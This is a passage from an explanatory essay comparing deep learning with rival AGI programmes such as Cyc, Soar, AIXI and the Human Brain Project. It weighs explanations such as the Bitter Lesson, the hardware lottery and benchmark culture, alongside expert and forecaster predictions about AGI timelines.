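Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, thinks the problem lies deeper. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and excels at it, but has a worse career than a student who practises for 100 hours and does quite well. Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expected the field to return to an age of research, in which new ideas matter more. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is working on such ideas but has disclosed too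 little for outsiders to judge whether they are better. Astra is much better at mathematics than at understanding what users want, which fits his comparison of models to the first student.

### Replacing language models or adding to them

Silver's plan comes closest to replacing language models entirely, because his agents would not start from human text. Sutton also wants a different kind of learner. LeCun would put a world model at the centre and make language secondary. Hyperon, the Thousand Brains Project and brain emulation are also possible replacements, though none has come close to matching the abilities of language models.

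Others are already combining these approaches with language models. *V-JEPA Policy* (2026) describes VLA-JEPA, which adds a JEPA's predictions to a model already trained on images and language. It also describes *JEPA-WAM* (2026), whose predictor starts with weights from Qwen, Alibaba's language model. Silver and Sutton accept that an agent could use a language model to choose or evaluate actions while it plans. Program search works better when a language model proposes the programs. Continual learning could in principle be a new way of training the same transformers.

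Nearly all these proposals also use deep learning. JEPA is a way of training neural networks, AlphaZero contains a neural network, and Chollet wants one to guide his search. The disagreement is mostly about what a network should learn from and what should be built around it, so if LeCun or Silver succeeded, that would count against language models but not against deep learning.

### What experts and forecasters expect

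In the most widely quoted poll on the subject, which accompanied the AAAI report of March 2025, 76 percent of those who answered considered it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. According to The Decoder, the weaknesses the report found in current systems include long-term planning, continual learning, structured memory of past events and causal reasoning.

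The survey had 475 respondents. About 20 percent were students, 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation, and only 19 percent worked in corporate research, which produces the largest models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about. About 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose robots and other embodied AI, while AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* records 36 percent for its own topic. The 76 percent figure therefore probably covers only a self-selected part of the sample. Respondents answered by early 2025, when training on checkable rewards was new and GPT-5 did not exist.

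The question's wording also means that people could answer "unlikely" whether they think language models are useless or think they need one more improvement, such as better memory. AAAI separately asked what share of symbolic methods human-level reasoning would require. Of those who answered, 61.8 percent said at least half, and 24.8 percent said three quarters or more. Reasoning models have since succeeded with symbols mostly confined to their tools, which suggests that many of these estimates were too high.

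In October 2024, 267 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median probability of 95 percent in answer to Barnett's question, *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?* The mean was lower, at 84.8 percent, because a minority strongly disagreed. This is compatible with the AAAI result, since an AGI could be based on deep learning and still need much more than scaling.

Forecasters are less confident that transformers will keep their lead over longer periods. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* (2020) showed a 90 percent probability that they would still lead language modelling that December. Manifold's prediction market *Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs we currently use* put the chance that the best AI system would be recognisable as a modified language model of 2024 at 80 percent for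 January 2027 and 52 percent for January 2030. Only four people had traded in the Manifold market, so its figures are little more than a few individuals' guesses, but they show how someone can expect language models to keep their lead for now without expecting them to be the final design.

The dates that experts give for AGI are even further apart. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute published newer forecasts in June 2026, using a high standard for AGI that required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Its median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most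 of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on earlier questions, in 2047. The experts' two answers together imply only about a 40 percent chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described superhuman programmers arriving in 2027, relies much more on recent trends. In April 2026 it estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours in the spring of 2026 to a working year of 2,000 hours around the end of 2028, after about seven doublings.

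Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from definitions, since a program that succeeds half the time at a year's worth of programming would not meet the institute's standard. Much of the rest comes from disagreement over whether continual learning, physical common sense and judgment will improve along with the measured skills or each need a separate discovery. Only those who expect the first have reason to extend the trend. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But the benchmarks mostly measure what language models already do well, and they would give little evidence of a missing ability until somebody built a test for it.

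## What separated the approach that grew from those that did not

Deep learning was one of several serious candidates in 2010, and the only one that has since grown into a large industry. The table compares what each programme needed and how it could improve along the way. An automatic measure of progress is a score that a program can calculate without human judgement, such as the percentage of photographs that a network identifies correctly.

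| Programme | What it needed to succeed | Did more computing power improve it directly? | Did it have an automatic measure of progress? | Did it pay its way before reaching AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain emulation | Detailed scans and a way to infer how living neurons behave | Partly: it allowed larger simulations but supplied no missing measurements | Only for small circuits with recorded activity | No, it relied on grants |
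| Soar and ACT-R | The right fixed mechanisms and a great deal of knowledge | Little | Only for single tasks | Partly, through military training |
| OpenCog | Several methods that help one another | Unproven | No | No |
| Approximations of AIXI | An efficient search for good programs | Yes, but with tiny returns | Yes: reward, or the size of a compressed file | No |
| Hierarchical temporal memory | A correct theory of the cortex | Little evidence | Partly: prediction errors on data streams | Hardly |
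| Cyc | Millions of rules, then learning by reading | Little | No, only a count of rules | Modestly, through work for customers |
| Watson | Text, and scoring programs for each kind of question | Mainly by making answers faster | Yes: accuracy on old clues | Partly, but it failed in medicine |
| Deep learning | Large datasets and fast parallel processors | Yes | Yes: error on new examples | Yes, in speech, images and translation |

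Only deep learning has a clear "yes" in all of the last three columns, and the three properties strengthened one another. Training uses the measured error to correct the weights, so developers could often lower the error by buying more computing power and data. Models with lower error made better products, and income from those products paid for more computing power. Each of the other programmes lacked some part of this cycle. For example, IBM could measure Watson's accuracy, but to raise it, engineers had to write better scoring programs.

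### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known explanation comes from Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay that appeared a year before GPT-3. He argued that AI researchers keep repeating the same mistake:

1. They build their own understanding of a problem into a program.
2. This helps in the short term and is personally satisfying.
3. Improvement then levels off, and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of further progress.
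4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which applies much more computation through search and learning.

According to Sutton, this happens because researchers plan as if the available computation were constant. If the price of computation halves every two years, it falls to about a third over a three-year project but to about a thousandth over twenty years. His examples come from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

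His argument fits Cyc and Soar well, but AIXI is a difficult case for it. AIXI contains no human knowledge of any domain, and its approximations rely on search and learning, the two methods he recommends. But AIXItl, the version with limits on time and program length, gains little from more computation. The computation it needs doubles with every bit added to the programs it considers, so a thousand times more would let it consider programs only ten bits longer, little more than one typed character. The same increase removes about two thirds of a language model's avoidable loss, according to DeepMind's formula. A general method that can use more computation therefore also has to improve enough with the amount available, and the essay gives no way to tell in advance which methods will.

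Critics also point out that successful systems contain a good deal of human design. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision networks build in convolution, but he lists symmetries among the things that researchers should leave out. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a counterexample from physics, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's work on networks that predict the forces between atoms. If someone rotates a molecule, the forces rotate with it, and some networks have this symmetry built in. These networks kept their advantage over the others as they grew, and the rate of improvement depended on the design. If one network's error were proportional to computation^−0.2 and another's to computation^−0.1, a million times more computation would reduce the first error by a factor of 16 and the second by a factor of only 4. *The Illusion of Replacement* argues that most of the wider debate has relied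 on assertion and isolated demonstrations instead of measurements like these.

Language models' reliance on human data is a more serious complication for Sutton's argument. He wanted machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", but these models are first trained on what people have discovered and written down. Although their success supports his advice not to build knowledge in by hand, it doesn't show that computation can replace human knowledge.

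*Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the lesson holds only where data are plentiful and conditions stay the same. When conditions change and the data are noisy, simple methods that build in knowledge of the field can do better, because extra computation may just fit the noise. Text prediction has unusually plentiful data, but a new disease or a financial crisis may not. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) objects to the popular reading of the essay as "Scale Is All You Need", partly because collecting more data eventually stops adding variety.

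Even if the Bitter Lesson is correct, it does not imply that scaling leads to general intelligence. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but distinguishes knowledge of a domain from specialisation in it. Developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a program that predicts their shapes, but the program still benefits from working only on proteins. Scaling could have produced only excellent narrow systems. Language models became general because predicting text happens to use a very wide range of skills.

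### The hardware lottery

The available computation also has to suit the approach. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the neural network. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Ordinary processors did this poorly because they had to move data to and from memory through a single narrow channel.

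Engineers built special machines for AI in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of the machines that came into use suited logic programming, and the neural network chips were too expensive to keep improving without a mass market. Video games created a mass market for graphics processors, which happened to be good at the calculations neural networks need. Hooker notes that Google used 16,000 processor cores for its experiment with cat pictures in 2012, and that a year later another group did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors.

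The comparison shows how much researchers gained from graphics processors, but it also suggests that neural networks would have succeeded without them. The method already worked on ordinary processors, which a rich company could use to train a very large network. Without graphics processors, progress would have been slower and more expensive, and fewer university groups could have taken part.

The hardware lottery can explain why the other programmes stayed small only if different hardware would have helped them. Soar lacked knowledge, which no chip could have supplied. Emulation had its own machines. The Human Brain Project developed two computing systems modelled on the brain, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, and opened them to outside researchers, according to Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*. These systems did not produce an emulation, because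 the main shortage was of measurements from living brains. Symbolic AI had also been lucky in its programming languages. Hooker notes that LISP and Prolog, the field's favourites until the mid-1990s, were well suited to logic and awkward for neural networks.

The lottery is more convincing as an explanation of which neural networks won. Transformers replaced recurrent networks partly because they suit graphics processors better. Capsule networks, a proposed improvement on convolutional ones, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on graphics processors. Developing a new chip takes two to three years and typically costs $30 million to $80 million by Hooker's figures, so manufacturers design for methods that already have customers, which prolongs those methods' advantage. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can steer hardware design as well as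 follow it. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips built for transformers could lead developers to neglect alternatives, such as models that write text by gradually refining a whole passage.

### Benchmarks, companies and careers

A third explanation is about how researchers judge progress. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces deep learning's rise to the late 1980s, when American government funders had lost patience with rival schools of AI that made large promises and could not agree on how to judge one another. The funders began to ask for benchmarks, which are shared datasets on which groups compete for the highest accuracy. Funders could then see who was ahead without understanding the theory, and newcomers could contribute without joining a school.

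Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning took over "not because of any major intellectual advancement" but because it benefited uniquely from large datasets and faster computers. This conclusion undervalues inventions such as the transformer. Their explanation is also less purely social than it first appears, because the ability to benefit from data and computers is a technical property.

Benchmarks could also help researchers who were not already powerful. AlexNet's creators had two gaming graphics cards and an unfashionable method, but nobody could dispute their error rate. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma. He thinks that without benchmarks such as ImageNet, the field might have taken many more years to accept it, and might still not have.

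Social factors better explain why the lead then became so large. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes a cycle in which benchmarks reward accuracy, large networks excel at it, and those networks are so hard to interpret that researchers can judge them by little except benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists several other kinds of machine learning, including Bayesian networks, that faded quickly after about 2014. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) found that the variety of topics in AI papers had stopped growing, and that research involving companies was less varied than academic work but more influential.

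The AGI community mostly did not take part in this system. Its members had chosen not to set a fixed sequence of milestones, which was fair to every programme but meant that none could win over sceptics as AlexNet had.

### Surveys of AGI projects

The number of active artificial general intelligence projects hardly grew between 2017 and 2020, according to two surveys by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017) found 45 projects in 30 countries, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. Most of the increase came from a more thorough search, which identified 70 projects that had been active in 2017.

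Twelve of the original 45 projects, including Arel's DeSTIN, had become inactive by 2020, but ACT-R, AIXI, Cyc, HTM, LIDA, NARS, OpenCog and Soar were still on the list. The survey counted a project as active if it had published anything, even a blog post, within three years, so a project could stay on the list without making progress. Most of the older programmes survived but stayed small while deep learning grew.

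Between 2017 and 2020, the number of AGI projects in private companies rose from 32 to 39, while the number in academic institutions fell from 21 to 15, mainly because project leaders moved to other work or retired. Of the 72 projects in 2020, 53 had roughly 15 full-time staff or fewer. Only four had about 50 or more: DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were brain simulation projects, so it is hard to argue that emulation failed simply because nobody would fund a large team.

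Fitzgerald and colleagues left out deep learning projects with no stated goal of building AGI, because there were so many that they would have dominated the results. They classed Google Brain, where several of the transformer's inventors had worked, as mainly a narrow AI group. The technology that now leads the field therefore came partly from a laboratory that a careful survey of AGI research excluded. Translation and speech recognition paid for much of the research behind language models, although Pennachin and Goertzel had doubted that work on narrow problems would lead to general intelligence.

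### The same money spent elsewhere

The Human Brain Project is the best evidence of what a large budget could do for another approach. The European Union promised it €1 billion in 2013, when DeepMind was still a startup. It received €607 million over ten years, of which €406 million came from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. Pipa and colleagues, who assessed the project for the European Commission, describe the whole €607 million as EU funding, but *Final Human Brain Project Summit*, an event announcement, confirms that the total includes contributions from the project's partners.

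Deep learning's early success did not come from outspending its rivals. DeepMind's founders began with a couple of million dollars. Cyc spent about $200 million over four decades, and the China-Brain Project had 10.5 million renminbi for four years.

The Human Brain Project did not produce a simulated human brain, but it funded useful science. Its researchers mapped about 200 brain regions in detail and built personalised brain models, which a clinical trial with 356 patients is testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. Pipa and colleagues judge the project a success, largely because it created EBRAINS, a shared platform for brain data and software. It exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets, particularly those for the number of institutions that used the platform or contributed to it. These targets measured participation, so managers could not use them to judge whether a simulation was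 becoming more like a brain.

Critics blamed a lack of focus, and the figures are consistent with this. Divided equally among 155 institutions, €607 million comes to about €3.9 million each over the decade. A more concentrated project might have achieved more, so the result does not prove that emulation was a bad investment. But even if the entire budget had gone to mapping neurons, at the recent cost of about $100 per neuron in young zebrafish, it would have covered fewer than seven million, less than a tenth of a mouse brain.

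At Cyc's average cost of $7 per rule, the same budget would have paid for about 95 million rules. Cyc already has about 30 times as many rules as Lenat originally aimed for, so tripling the number again would probably not have changed the outcome. The case of OpenCog is less clear, because Goertzel's group never had the money to build a version large enough to test whether its methods help one another.

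It is also somewhat artificial to imagine giving each programme deep learning's budget. Investors increased that budget in stages after 2010 as results came in, and the older programmes rarely had results that would have justified another stage.

### One history

All these explanations came after most of the events they explain, or at least after deep learning had begun to win. With eight programmes and one winner, it is easy to find properties that single out the winner. Suppose that coin tosses decided which programmes had which properties. The chance that the winner would have three particular properties, and that no other programme would have all three, is

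1/8 × (7/8)⁷ ≈ 0.05

This evidence is weaker than it looks because an analyst could have chosen many other properties. Ten candidate properties form 120 sets of three, and about six of those sets would single out the winner by chance. The pattern in the table deserves more confidence than that count suggests because it has a known mechanism, part of which scaling experiments have confirmed. But nobody can rerun the past fifteen years without video games or ImageNet. Hooker makes the same point about her own theory when she says it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

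After most researchers and money moved to deep learning, the lack of results from other approaches became weaker evidence of what they could do. Wang observes that many people now treat AGI and language models as the same thing and do not know that alternatives exist.

Most mainstream AI research from the 1960s to the mid-1980s was symbolic. Symbolic AI had suitable programming languages and generous funding, but it later lost its lead. Anyone extrapolating from its early success would have chosen the wrong technology. Deep learning has a much stronger record than symbolic AI had then, but its growth depended on tasks with plentiful data and automatic scoring, which much other work lacks.
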